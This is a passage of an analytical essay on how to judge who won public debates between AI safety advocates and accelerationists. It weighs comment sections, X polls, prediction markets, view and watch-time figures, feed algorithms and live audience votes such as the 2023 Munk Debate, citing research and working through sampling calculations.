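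LessWrong commenters discussed Yudkowsky's manner seriously. One, who said they were no fan of his, compared him to Richard Stallman, the eccentric free software campaigner. The free software movement also had respectable spokesmen, who reached different people than Stallman did. The commenter reasoned that Yudkowsky similarly attracts unusual people who then spread the message very effectively, and that others can be the respectable spokesmen. The plea's author replied that the general public matters more than steampunk enthusiasts. Another commenter suspected that modern audiences are tired of polished professionals and might not mind a silly hat, but admitted having no proof.

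Appearance can affect how people judge a debate. In *The Power of Television Images* (2003), the political scientist James Druckman randomly assigned people to watch or only listen to the first 1960 debate between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon. Those who watched were more likely to think that Kennedy had won. This makes it less surprising that a listener and the Substack essayist disagreed so sharply about the same hour of talk, though the experiment doesn't show that a steampunk hat hurts a speaker.

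The plea also cited a poll on a Reddit forum for fans of the podcaster Sam Harris, in which 300 of 571 respondents said that people should not take Yudkowsky seriously. A LessWrong commenter thought that winning over nearly half was a good result for someone with such an alarming message. The plea's author replied that the poll had asked about taking Yudkowsky seriously, which people can do without agreeing with him. That distinction is fair, but the poll was opt-in and was not about the debate with 47F. It also didn't record what respondents thought before they first heard Yudkowsky speak, so it can't show whether his appearances gain or lose support.

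Assessing the plea requires a different comparison in any case. Even if Yudkowsky behaved better than 47F and so won on manner, he may have harmed his cause by taking part. Testing this would mean showing the debate to some people and not to others, then asking both groups how seriously they take AI risk. The author proposed a poll on Yudkowsky's skill as a speaker and a bet on the result. The commenter was willing to bet but not to run the poll, and the discussion moved on.

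Few comments mentioned AI itself. One Substack reader wrote that Yudkowsky believes reality can kill people however clever their arguments are, while 47F believes the future is too uncertain to settle the question. Another thought the technical details mattered less than the political question of whether anyone should build such systems, and who should decide. Nobody in these discussions addressed the lottery analogy or reported changing their estimate of the risk.

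The post was about Yudkowsky's image, and commenters usually respond to the post, so the comments don't show that viewers cared mostly about clothes. At least one participant on LessWrong had neither watched the debate nor read a transcript, and another implied that they had not finished it. The argument was also hard to discuss because 47F had presented so little of it.

### Who writes the comments

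Comment sections leave out most of a debate's audience. In *Participation Inequality* (2006), the web usability researcher Jakob Nielsen offered a rule of thumb that 90% of the people in an online community only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% write most of the content. One LessWrong commenter said the debate had 17,000 YouTube views. If every view were a different person and Nielsen's rule held, 15,300 of them would have written nothing and 170 would have written most of the comments. The rule is old and rough, but most viewers would still have written nothing even if the true share of commenters were several times higher.

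Studies of news and politics suggest that commenters aren't typical viewers, so their comments may not reflect how the wider audience judged a debate. *News Commenters and News Comment Readers* (Stroud, Van Duyn and Peacock, 2016), a survey of Americans, found that about one in seven had ever commented on news. Commenters were more often men, and had less education and lower incomes, than people who only read the comments.

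Kim, Guess and colleagues (2021) found in *The Distorting Prism of Social Media* that people who often commented on Facebook were more interested in politics and held more polarised opinions than people who seldom did. They also asked a nationally representative sample to write comments on news articles, and found that the real comments on the same articles were much more toxic. This is strong evidence of self-selection, because the main difference between the two groups was that the real commenters had chosen to write.

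In an experiment within the same project, people who had seen toxic comments wrote more toxic ones themselves. *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* (Bor and Petersen, 2022), which draws on surveys and experiments with more than 8,000 people, found less evidence that the internet itself makes people hostile. It reports that people who are hostile in political discussions online are mostly hostile offline too. However, many more strangers see their hostility when it happens online.

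None of these studies looked at debates about AI, whose commenters may well be more educated than people who comment on the news. The finding about polarised opinions seems the most likely to apply to AI debates as well, because someone with a P(doom) of 95% or zero has more reason to comment than someone who was bored by both debaters and stopped watching.

A few enthusiasts can also fill a comment section. YouTube awards crowns to the most active viewers of a livestream. During one broadcast in spring 2026, Shapira greeted the holder of the third crown and remarked that he was seeing a lot of comments from that person on his videos. The example shows that the number of comments can exceed the number of people commenting, though it proves nothing about the debate with 47F.

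### Which comments people see

YouTube normally shows top comments first and chooses them partly by likes. A comment that appeals to the channel's regular viewers therefore tends to rise, and most people read only the first few. Early comments also have more time to collect likes. This favors a joke about the opening, which someone can post within five minutes of the video's release, over a fair assessment of an hour-long debate, which takes at least an hour.

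The host can also shape the discussion, because a channel's owner can pin a comment to the top, delete comments, block chosen words and hide a particular user's comments from everyone else. There is no sign that Shapira removed criticism of Yudkowsky or praise for 47F, and he had little motive to hide comments about a spectacle he was happy to discuss on air. But a reader can't tell from the remaining comments whether anyone deleted others. When Shapira and his producer read comments out on 8 May, their audience heard only the ones they picked.

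The channel's existing audience probably matters more than moderation. The debate went out on Shapira's personal channel, but he promoted it on a Doom Debates livestream and to his followers on X, so many of its viewers must have known him as a safety advocate. Some had also made up their minds early. Four days before the debate came out, a viewer in the livestream chat complained that 47F's posts on X sounded juvenile. If that viewer later commented that 47F had behaved badly, the comment would reflect both the debate and the viewer's earlier opinion.

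### Whether comments change the verdict

Comments can also influence the people who read them. The best evidence comes from *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013), a field experiment on a social news site where users vote comments up or down. The researchers randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive a single false upvote, a single false downvote or no false vote. A false upvote made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to upvote it. The advantage then grew, and these comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average.

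The false downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted further downvotes, but other users corrected them. The researchers found the lasting effect of false upvotes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in information technology or general news. A debate on AI risk could belong to either group. The study was also not conducted on YouTube, so the 25% figure should not be applied directly to comments on the Yudkowsky debate.

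Votes on comments don't directly measure who people thought won a debate. Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011) studied that question more directly in *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates*. British broadcasters had begun to show a "worm", a line that moves up and down on the screen as a panel of undecided voters reacts to the speakers. The researchers showed 150 people a live election debate from 2010 with a worm that they had secretly manipulated to favour one of the party leaders. Most viewers did not notice. The false worm affected whom they thought had won, whom they preferred as prime minister and how they intended to vote.

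This is fairly alarming evidence for anyone who assumes viewers judge debates independently. But 150 people is a small sample, and the researchers asked about voting intentions straight after the debate, when any influence was fresh. A worm is also harder to ignore than a comment section. It moves during every answer and seems to show the opinion of a neutral panel, while a YouTube viewer has to scroll down to read the comments and may not think much of the people who wrote them.

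In *The Influence of Online Comments on Perceptions of Antimarijuana Public Service Announcements on YouTube*, Walther, DeAndrea and colleagues (2010) showed people anti-drug videos alongside actual YouTube comments that either praised or mocked the videos. The comments affected how good people thought the videos were, but their effect on attitudes to marijuana depended on how far the viewer identified with the commenters. If debates work the same way, a comment calling Yudkowsky embarrassing could easily lower a stranger's opinion of his performance without changing their view of AI. It might change both for a LessWrong reader who sees the commenter as one of their own.

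Hostile comments can have a different effect. For *The "Nasty Effect"* (2014), Anderson, Brossard and colleagues had 1,183 Americans read the same neutral blog post about nanotechnology, followed by comments that made similar points either civilly or with insults. Supporters and opponents of the technology who read the civil comments judged its risks much as their earlier views would suggest, while those who read the rude ones were further apart. An average across all the readers could have missed much of this effect, because the insults did not move everyone in the same direction.

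The evidence concerns the risks of a new technology that most people know little about, which is close enough to AI for the result to be worrying. By this evidence, a comment section full of insults about doomers or about 47F might reinforce viewers' existing attitudes, whether worried or relaxed, even if the debate itself had changed nobody's mind. Researchers who surveyed viewers a day later would probably attribute the whole change to the debate.

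Shapira's viewers could read the comments while the video was playing. Someone who saw "already unhinged" in the first minute would have known to look for such behaviour later, and might then have liked the comment or posted something similar. Ten comments that agree may therefore reflect anywhere from one to ten independent judgements of the debate.

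## Polls on X and engagement figures

No poll on X asking who won a debate between accelerationists and safety advocates seems to survive with its wording, vote count and result. View counts and audience figures are easier to find.

### The missing polls

The September 2023 debate is the most likely to have produced a poll, because it took place on X among people who post there constantly. When Shapira rereleased the recording, Doom Debates (2025) described the participants and their disagreements but reported no vote. Mowshowitz followed the quarrel between Verdon and Leahy on X and complained about it, but *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* doesn't cite a poll either.

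Someone may well have run a poll on X about who won. A poll disappears if its author deletes the post, and a screenshot can leave out the account that posted it. Anyone who says that X users thought Verdon won should be able to name the account, the exact question, the answer options and the number of votes.

One public vote concerns the debate between Buterin and Verdon. On 10 April 2026, the day after a16z reran the episode, a user of the discussion site Society Speaks posted five statements about it for people to agree or disagree with. The site analyses opinions only once there are at least seven participants and twenty votes. In October 2026, the vote's page still showed no participants or votes.

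Even many votes on that page would not have shown who won, because the statements are about policy. One is that AI acceleration should be decentralised to prevent concentrated power, which both Buterin and Verdon could probably accept. Another is that the debate shows the need for "balanced regulatory frameworks", which few people would openly oppose.

Prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome and the price serves as an estimate of its probability, don't help either. No market on the winner of any of these debates seems to survive, including any that an X poll would have settled. The closest is *Will Eliezer Yudkowsky talk like a normal person before 2030?*, a bet on his future style that traders put at 22%. Its creator was reacting to Yudkowsky's performance in a debate with the streamer Destiny, and thought that his specialist terms and long, vague answers made people think he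 was dodging the question.

Before Yudkowsky debated 47F, a man offered in a post, which Shapira read out, to put $10,000 in escrow on a bet that the recording would be released, contrary to 47F's prediction. The outcome of the bet did not depend on who debated better.

Markets on other debates show why a price might not have meant much. Accrue, a site that tracks prediction markets, lists one on a debate between needgod.net and Joe Heschmeyer. Its creator promised to settle it by personal judgment, and it attracted two traders. *VP debate*, a market on the 2024 vice-presidential debate between Tim Walz and JD Vance, had a better rule because its creator relied on polls by established pollsters or major media outlets. One trader still thought the bet was less about debating skill than about whom the pollsters would want to show as the winner. Another expected the more popular ticket to win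 such polls.

Those traders reasoned sensibly. Traders have to predict whatever will settle the market, so if an X poll settles it, a good trader should study the followers of the account that will post the poll and might not need to watch the debate.

### How a poll on X gets its voters

Whoever posts a poll on X offers two to four answers and keeps the vote open for between five minutes and seven days. Each account can vote once. People who have not voted can't see the running totals until the poll closes, which stops them from simply joining the majority, though they can still read the replies.

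Votes in X polls are anonymous, even to the person who posted the poll. Nobody knows how many voters watched the debate, how many saw only a clip and how many voted for a friend. One person with three accounts can vote three times. Voters' ages, countries and prior opinions about AI are also unknown, so nobody can adjust the result for them as a pollster would.

The first people to vote in a poll on X mostly follow the account that posted it. AllSides, a news site that tries to bridge political divides, was unusually frank about its audience's influence in *We Polled Our Twitter Followers During Democratic Debates*. It attributed a 94% result to its followers' interest in understanding the other side. It was also not surprised that most voters wanted longer debates, since many people in its audience call themselves news junkies.

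A repost then shows the poll to different people. Suppose an e/acc account posts a poll and the first 1,000 votes go 740 to 260 for Verdon. A prominent safety advocate reposts it, which brings in 3,000 more voters, and only 26% of them choose Verdon. He now loses with 1,520 of 4,000 votes, or 38%, although nobody has changed their mind about the debate. He would have won if the poll had closed before the repost.

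Reposts don't necessarily make a poll's voters more typical of the debate's audience. A poll shared only among e/acc accounts can collect far more votes and stay just as lopsided. Two polls asking the same question about the same debate can therefore produce opposite results, and the people who posted them can both truthfully report that thousands voted.

### How large the bias can be

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of account matters. Suppose that half of all viewers favour each camp and that 90% of each camp names its own debater as the winner. The true result is a tie. An account whose followers are 80% from one camp now runs a poll, and its followers vote at equal rates. The share for that camp's debater is

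0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Suppose the full audience is evenly split between the two camps, and 90% of each camp thinks its own debater won. If an account draws 80% of its followers from one camp, its poll would give that camp's debater 74% of the vote, with 72 points from loyal followers and 2 from followers in the other camp who think their own side lost. An account with 80% of its followers from the other camp would give the same debater 26%. Both polls would be 24 points away from the full audience's 50%.

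With 10,000 votes, the sampling error (the likely error from chance alone) is about 0.9 points at the 95% confidence level, far smaller than the 24-point bias. Reporting the first poll as "74%, plus or minus one" would therefore give a precise estimate only of what that account's voters think.

The same polls can hide a clear defeat. Suppose that the e/acc debater does badly, so that only 70% of his own camp and 5% of the other camp think he won. In an evenly divided audience he gets 37.5%. But the account with 80% e/acc followers would report

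0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.57,

a comfortable victory. The drop from 74% to 57% does contain information about his performance, since the same followers would have given him 74% for a drawn debate. A regular series of polls from one account might therefore be useful, if the same kinds of people voted each time. A single poll has no such baseline.

Averaging polls from opposing accounts is another possible remedy. In this example, a poll by the mirror-image account would show 18%, and averaging that with 57% gives the correct figure, 37.5%. This works only because the two accounts are perfect opposites and the whole audience is evenly split. Verdon's and Yudkowsky's followers are unlikely to balance that closely, and anyone who knew enough about them to correct for the imbalance would have little need to average the polls.

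### Election polls on X

Researchers have checked Twitter polls against elections, whose results are eventually known. In *Analyzing Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls* (2024), Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues examined nearly 2,000 polls from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. The polls strongly favoured Donald Trump, while conventional surveys favoured the Democratic candidates. Older men had written a disproportionate number of the Twitter polls, and a candidate's place in the list of answers was related to the result.

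The researchers also found a way to correct much of the bias. They inferred the characteristics of people who interacted with the polls and reweighted the results to resemble the electorate, and their best estimates came within one or two points. But the method depended on having many polls on the same question and election results to compare them with, and a single poll about Hotz and Yudkowsky provides neither. There is also no census of people who watched the debate, so a researcher wouldn't know what audience the reweighted results should resemble.

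*Election Polls on Social Media* (2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, looked for manipulation in polls from 2020. The public vote counts sometimes differed from those shown privately to the accounts that posted the polls, and the researchers thought that purchased votes might explain the gap. Before election day, accounts that took part in election polls were more likely to be bots than they were afterward, and the results were more biased. This is fairly good evidence that some people cared enough to interfere, but it doesn't show how much of the bias they caused, because ordinary supporters voting honestly can produce a large bias by themselves.

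X polls about AI may not be skewed in the same direction. Trump's supporters and the e/acc movement are different groups, and safety advocates also have many followers on X. Nobody has measured which side an average X poll on AI would favour.

### Clinton and Trump, 2016

After the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in September 2016, pollsters and news sites used different methods to ask who had won. Addady (2016) collected the results in *Polls Paint Different Pictures of Who Won Last Night's Debate* while the online votes were still open.

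| Poll | Who answered | Responses | Clinton won | Trump won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/ORC | Debate viewers polled by CNN | 521 | 62% | 27% |
| Public Policy Polling | Screened voters who had agreed to watch | 1,002 | 51% | 40% |
| Fox News | Opt-in | Over 13,000 | 34% | 50% |
| *Fortune* | Opt-in | Over 600,000 | 47% | 53% |
| CNBC | Opt-in | Over 1 million | 33% | 67% |
| *Time* | Opt-in | About 1.6 million | 45% | 55% |

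Clinton won both polls of selected viewers and lost all four opt-in polls. CNN's poll had about one respondent for every 2,000 in CNBC's, but it was a much better guide. Its sampling error was about four points, far too small to reverse Clinton's 35-point lead.

The opt-in polls also differ from each other. Trump got 67% from CNBC's voters and 55% from *Time*'s, a gap of 12 points, although chance should have moved either figure by only about a tenth of a point. The two sites must have reached different groups of people. This disagreement is visible without CNN's result, so comparing several polls is a useful check when no scientific poll exists, though it can't show which poll is closer to the truth.

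Even the better polls disagreed about the size of Clinton's lead, which was 35 points in one and 11 in the other. CNN reported that its debate viewers were more Democratic than voters as a whole, so its result applied only to people who watched. But independents who watched also preferred Clinton, by 54% to 33%, so party loyalty alone is unlikely to explain her victory.

Some of Trump's supporters had tried to skew the online votes. Addady cites a *Daily Dot* report that they organised on Reddit and 4chan, two large discussion sites. A poll about AI would take much less organising to skew. If 1,000 people had split evenly between Leahy and Verdon, 500 extra votes for Verdon would raise his share to 67%, the same as Trump's with CNBC, and a link in one busy chat group might be enough to get them.

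Opt-in polls can pick the right leader but greatly exaggerate the lead. After a Democratic debate in October 2015, commentators mostly declared Hillary Clinton the winner over Bernie Sanders. *Did Hillary Clinton really win the Democratic debate?* (Addady, 2015) reported that three opt-in polls instead gave Sanders 57%, 72% and 81%. A survey through Google Consumer Surveys, which does not rely on people seeking out a poll, also put Sanders first, but with 44%. He led Clinton by 15 points in that survey and by 67 points in the most lopsided opt-in poll.

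### Counting posts instead of votes

Another approach is to collect what people post during a debate and score each post by whom it favours. This avoids relying on a single account's followers, because the researcher can search the whole platform. *On Twitter, Hillary Clinton won the debate* (Sides, 2016) describes an analysis of almost 270,000 tweets after the second debate of 2016. The tweets favoured Clinton, and early polls also suggested that she had won, though narrowly.

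Researchers at Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy analysed about 1.3 million tweets around a debate between Trump and Joe Biden. They tracked opinion minute by minute and found that posts about Biden turned from mostly hostile to clearly favourable. The change was visible ten minutes into the ninety-minute debate and lasted at least an hour afterwards. They concluded that Biden had "won" on Twitter, but warned that Twitter did not represent the public.

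For the AI debates, timing of this kind might show whether Leahy lost people during the vacuum question or when he talked about force. But the average post can change because different people start posting, so a change doesn't prove that anyone changed their opinion. Biden's supporters, for example, may have posted more once he started well. Researchers would need to follow the same accounts before and after to tell the difference.

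A writer at The Bulwark, an American political site, thought Twitter had completely misjudged a 2019 debate in which Kamala Harris attacked Joe Biden. Twitter users said Harris had destroyed him, but a Democracy Corps survey found that Biden's net favourability among African Americans had risen by 18 points, and another poll found almost no change in his overall favourability.

National polls in the days after the debate showed Harris gaining support and Biden slipping, so people on Twitter had noticed something real. But they overestimated the damage to Biden's reputation, which is a separate question from who debated better. Voters can be impressed with Harris and still like Biden as much as before. Someone who reads hundreds of posts about Verdon being humiliated could easily overestimate the damage to his reputation too.

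### Views and watch time

The debate between Hotz and Yudkowsky had about 202,000 YouTube views by June 2026, according to a count reproduced with Dwarkesh Podcast's video. That is far more than the 17,000 a LessWrong commenter reported in May for Yudkowsky and 47F, but the Hotz video had been online for almost three years. The YouTube count excludes people who watched the live broadcast on Twitter or listened to the podcast elsewhere.

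YouTube tries to count plays that someone started deliberately, and one person can add several views. A view also doesn't mean that the viewer heard the argument. Someone who left after ten minutes would still count, but Hotz didn't name what he thought was the crux of the debate until 84 minutes in.

View counts also depend heavily on the host. The Lex Fridman Podcast episode *George Hotz* (2023), a conversation with Hotz alone, came out about seven weeks before the debate. It had 1.45 million views by April 2024, roughly seven times as many as the debate had two years later. Fridman already had a much larger audience than Patel.

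Watch time is a better measure than view counts because it gives less weight to people who click and leave. In February 2026, *Why I Started Doom Debates* (Shapira, 2026) reported about 2,000 watch hours per video. The episodes Shapira listed that spring ran from 55 minutes to a little over two hours, so 2,000 hours equals about 900 to 2,200 complete viewings. The lumpenspace debate lasted an hour, so if it drew the average watch time, it had the equivalent of about 2,000 complete viewings.

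The actual audience was probably larger and less patient. Shapira told the other content creators that half or more of the viewers leave in the first minute. If 10,000 people start an hour-long debate and 5,000 leave after an average of thirty seconds, those 5,000 account for only about 42 of the 2,000 hours. The other 5,000 then watch for an average of about 23 minutes each, which is long enough to learn who seems confident but may not be long enough to hear both sides. The total would also be 2,000 hours if 2,000 people had stayed to the end, so it can't be used to tell the two audiences apart.

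| Figure | Reported value | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views, Hotz and Yudkowsky | 202,000 by June 2026 | Plays on YouTube | Repeat viewers, time watched, other platforms |
| Watch time, Doom Debates | About 2,000 hours per video, February 2026 | Total time that all viewers spent | Number of people and what they thought |
| Subscribers, Doom Debates | 150,000 in the transcript; probably nearer 15,000 | Accounts that chose to follow the channel | Whether they still watch |
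| Viewers at one moment, livestream of 1 May 2026 | 44 | People watching at that point | Everyone who watched later |
| Advertising income, Doom Debates | $400 a month | Money from YouTube's adverts | Donations and influence |

The transcript of Shapira's talk gives 150,000 subscribers, but it should probably read 15,000. He also said that anyone with an audience 25 or 50 times the size of his could live on advertising, and that on YouTube 500,000 might be enough, which implies an audience of 10,000 to 20,000. A channel with 150,000 subscribers would also be an odd match for $400 a month.

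It is easier to believe that the show's audience grew. A chapter title in Shapira's mid-2025 episode *Rationalist Podcasts Unite* reads "30,000 watch hours and growing", without giving a period. If that was the total for the show's first year, and he released about one episode a week, each episode averaged roughly 600 watch hours. The audience for each video would then have more than tripled by February 2026.

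Shapira says 96% of these viewers are male and 80% live in the United States, Britain or Canada. Out of 1,000 such viewers, only 40 would be women, too few to say much about whether women judge the debates differently. He was unhappy about the gender imbalance and attributed it partly to the online communities from which the show grew.

A survey could also show whether the opinions of Shapira's viewers are unusual. Jain (2026) reported in *NEW POLL* that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Shapira could ask his viewers the same two questions and compare the answers. His viewers probably differ more from voters in general on the second question, because people who watch an hour of discussion about extinction tend to think it matters.

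A small audience can still have influence. Shapira said that X was the most important platform for his show because the guests he wants are there, and he was pleased when Buterin or the head of a large technology company liked one of his posts. He also invites prominent people by posting a picture that looks like a trading card and encourages his followers to like it, hoping that a hundred likes will make the invitation harder to ignore. About one in ten accepts. Because these likes are meant to put pressure on the guest, they shouldn't be counted as votes for his side of the argument.

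### Likes, reposts and the feed

X counts a view each time a logged-in user sees a post, including the author and people who scroll past. A like is a little more informative, but people like posts because they agree, are amused or want to find them again. Since June 2024, X has shown only a post's author which accounts liked it, so outsiders can no longer check whether the likes on a clip of Verdon came from e/acc supporters or from opponents who thought he had embarrassed himself. YouTube has hidden dislike counts since 2021, so viewers can't tell whether a debate with 5,000 likes has 50 dislikes or 5,000.

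People often share an opponent's clip to mock it, which raises the clip's numbers just as praise does. In the ranking code Twitter published in 2023, the predicted chance that a user would reply to a post carried 27 times the weight of the predicted chance of a like, and friendly and hostile replies counted the same. Those weights applied in the year of the first debates, but X has since rebuilt its system, so they are no longer a guide to the feed.

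Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this kind of ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for several hundred users with the newest posts from accounts the same users followed. Among political posts, 62% of those chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest posts, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political posts, and said they felt worse about their opponents after reading them.

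The comparison is convincing because each user saw both kinds of post, but the differences are moderate. More than half of the newest political posts already expressed anger, so a large part of the hostility comes from the people who write on Twitter and from users' choices of whom to follow.

The political slant of X's feed matters too. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 (*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, 2026). The algorithm showed more conservative posts and fewer posts from traditional news outlets. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some issues, such as the criminal investigations of Trump. They did not become noticeably more hostile to the other party.

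In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did find that changing the feed more directly affected hostility. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that moved hostile and antidemocratic political posts up or down their X feeds. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. These changes are small, but the experiment lasted only ten days.

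These experiments concern American party politics. "Doomers" and "accelerationists" probably provoke the same reactions, but someone would have to repeat the experiments with posts about AI to know. LessWrong commenters discussing Verdon and Leahy were already worried about a culture war centred on Twitter. One of them thought nobody could have a meaningful exchange there and advised safety advocates to stay away.

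The contrast between Verdon's manner on the podcast and his posts afterwards gives this view some support. A user who saw only the posts would have seen a much angrier dispute than someone who had listened for two and a half hours. If the angry posts also spread further, as the evidence from 2023 suggests, many people may have judged who won by the argument that followed the debate.

The feed can also affect later polls. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, users of the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists and kept following them after switching back to the chronological feed. This may be why turning the algorithm off did not reverse its political effect. If a mocking clip of Leahy similarly leads people to follow e/acc accounts, those people will be among the first to see the next poll those accounts post.

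## Votes by live audiences

None of the six debates between accelerationists and safety advocates has a reported audience vote. The closest evidence comes from audience votes taken before and after two AI debates between other speakers. Researchers have also studied more than a hundred debates on other subjects that used the same kind of ballot.

### How a minority can win

The best-known version of this ballot comes from Intelligence Squared US, a New York debate series now called Open to Debate. Audience members vote for the motion, against it or undecided, both before and after the debate, and the side whose share grows most wins. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) chose to study this series in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* because the rule separates persuasion from the audience's earlier leaning.

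A side can win even when most of the audience disagrees with it. In June 2013 the series debated whether cutting the Pentagon's budget was a gift to America's enemies. According to figures O'Connell collected from the series' website for *Winning a Debate*, 20% of the audience agreed beforehand and 58% disagreed. Afterwards 29% agreed and 66% disagreed. Both sides gained from the undecided, but the side arguing for the motion won because it gained nine points and its opponents gained eight.

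Audience members record their opinions on the motion, not on the debaters' performance. John Donvan, the series' moderator, described the vote loosely when he told Slate (2015) that the audience votes on which side argued best.

### The Munk Debate of June 2023

The best-known debate on existential risk from AI in which the audience voted took place on 22 June 2023 at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. The event sold out, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued for it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

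None of the four debaters spoke for e/acc. LeCun came closest, since he thought that too much caution would stifle innovation and that AI should be open source. Mitchell objected that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Someone who wants strict regulation could agree with her and vote against the motion, so the votes against it don't measure support for acceleration.

In the first vote, 67% supported the motion and 33% opposed it. The organisers also asked whether people might change their minds, and 92% said yes. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, called this extraordinary and possibly a record for the series. The speakers then gave six-minute opening statements and brief rebuttals, argued freely for about forty minutes, and summed up.

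At that point the voting system broke down, so the organisers emailed ballots to the audience. It is not known how many people returned them. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), by Karl von Wendt, a LessWrong writer who is worried about AI, gives the fullest account. Von Wendt skipped to the end of the recording and found a result of 61% to 39%. A commenter on his post copied out a different tally that the organisers published later, with 64% for the motion and 36% against.

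Sources also disagree about the size of the swing. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of 3% and names the opposing team as the winner. The tally that the commenter copied and Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* both give a gain of 4%. Rounding probably explains the difference. For example, 67.4% and 63.6% round to 67% and 64% but are 3.8 points apart. The best estimate is that support fell three or four points, from 67% to 64%, and that almost two-thirds of voters still thought AI was an existential threat.

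The emailed ballots are a bigger problem than the rounding. Suppose 1,000 people cast the first vote, 670 for the motion and 330 against, and nobody changed their mind. If 50% of the supporters and 57% of the opponents then answered the email, the organisers would receive 335 votes for and 188 against, and support would appear to have fallen from 67% to 64%. Opponents might have been slightly more likely to reply if they thought their side had done surprisingly well, and that alone could have produced the published result.

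There is a little evidence of a larger shift. When the electronic vote failed, Griffiths asked for a show of hands. Von Wendt counted the people visible behind the stage, found almost a tie, and thought Griffiths's words implied that the hall had no clear majority either. But the camera showed only a small part of the audience, and nobody knows how those people had voted at the start.

### Did the safety side lose?

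Von Wendt said he would have put himself among the 8% who were not prepared to change their minds, and that he had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. He still thought they had much better arguments, but admitted that LeCun and Mitchell came across as convincing.

Von Wendt suggested, in what he called a highly speculative explanation, that the opposing side gained because its two speakers disagreed. Mitchell thought superintelligent AI was not foreseeable and dismissed the danger as ungrounded speculation. LeCun accepted that such AI was possible and could be dangerous, but said that nobody would be stupid enough to build an unsafe one. Von Wendt thought LeCun looked moderate next to Mitchell, so undecided listeners may have settled on LeCun's position. He suggested that Bengio might do better beside someone more extreme, such as Yudkowsky. The votes can't test this theory because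 they don't show which opponent persuaded anyone.

One reader replied that the safety side hadn't really lost, because the change was small and the least decided people may have voted almost at random. The reader also thought Mitchell's confidence had helped her, and that her complaint about science fiction distracting from real harm would sound like common sense to most people. Another reader pointed out that 92% had said they could change their minds, but most apparently hadn't.

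The share of an audience open to changing their minds doesn't predict how far the vote will shift. Before a 2022 Munk Debate on whether to distrust the mainstream media, 82% said they were open to persuasion, fewer than at the AI debate. The journalist Matt Taibbi, who was on the winning side, reported in *Mainstream Media Slain in Canada* that his side started with 48% and won the most decisive victory in the series' history. A small net swing also doesn't show that few people changed their minds.

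Munk Debates (2023) also mistook the net swing of three points for the share of the audience that had changed their opinions. It introduced a news report on the result by saying that "only 3 percent" had done so.

A third reader thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, and regretted that the organisers had invited Tegmark. But the reader still moved towards Bengio's position, because some of his points were new, while the sceptics' points were ones the reader already knew and agreed with. This shift would have affected the swing only if it changed the reader's vote.

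### Forty switchers or 360

Suppose again that 1,000 people vote both times, and that the number in favour of the motion falls from 670 to 630. This is a net swing of four points, about the same as at the Munk Debate. The number of people who changed their votes to produce it could vary widely.

| | One-way change | Equal persuasion rates | Heavy two-way change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched from for to against | 40 | 80 | 200 |
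| Switched from against to for | 0 | 40 | 160 |
| Net swing to the opponents | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Gross change | 4% | 12% | 36% |
| Share of supporters who switched | 6% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of opponents who switched | 0% | 12% | 48% |

In the first case, the debate changed few people's minds, all in the same direction. In the last case, more than a third of the audience changed sides. The opponents of the motion won that debate too, although its supporters persuaded almost half of the people who had initially opposed it.

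The middle column may be the most important for the Munk result. Each side persuades 12% of the other's supporters, but the majority still loses supporters overall because 12% of 670 is about twice as many people as 12% of 330. LeCun and Mitchell could therefore have won without being any better at changing minds than Bengio and Tegmark.

The size of the audience also affects how seriously to take a swing. If nobody links the two ballots to individuals, a statistician has to treat them as two separate samples. The standard error of the change, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is then

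√(0.67 × 0.33 / 1,000 + 0.63 × 0.37 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 points. A four-point change is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. A three-point change would be only about 1.4. The real number of voters at the Munk Debate could have been larger or smaller than 1,000, so these figures are only an illustration.

Linking each person's two ballots makes the votes much more informative, because people who voted the same way twice no longer add noise. The test is then whether the people who switched sides split more unevenly than coin tosses would. If 200 people switch one way and 160 the other, the difference of 40 is about 2.1 standard errors. If 40 switch one way and none the other, the same difference is more than six standard errors. Neither calculation would correct for people who ignored the email.

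Linking each person's answers from before and after a debate is not difficult. Intelligence Squared has recorded individual changes since 2012, and in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the answers of 89 people who attended an event at Harvard.

Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern* reported that at an Intelligence Squared debate on whether Western democracy was threatening suicide, 8% of the audience switched from for to against and another 8% switched from against to for. These changes cancelled out, so the 16% of the audience who changed sides had no effect on the swing. The side that attracted most of the undecided won, as the undecided share fell from 28% of the audience to 6%.

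### An earlier debate on AI

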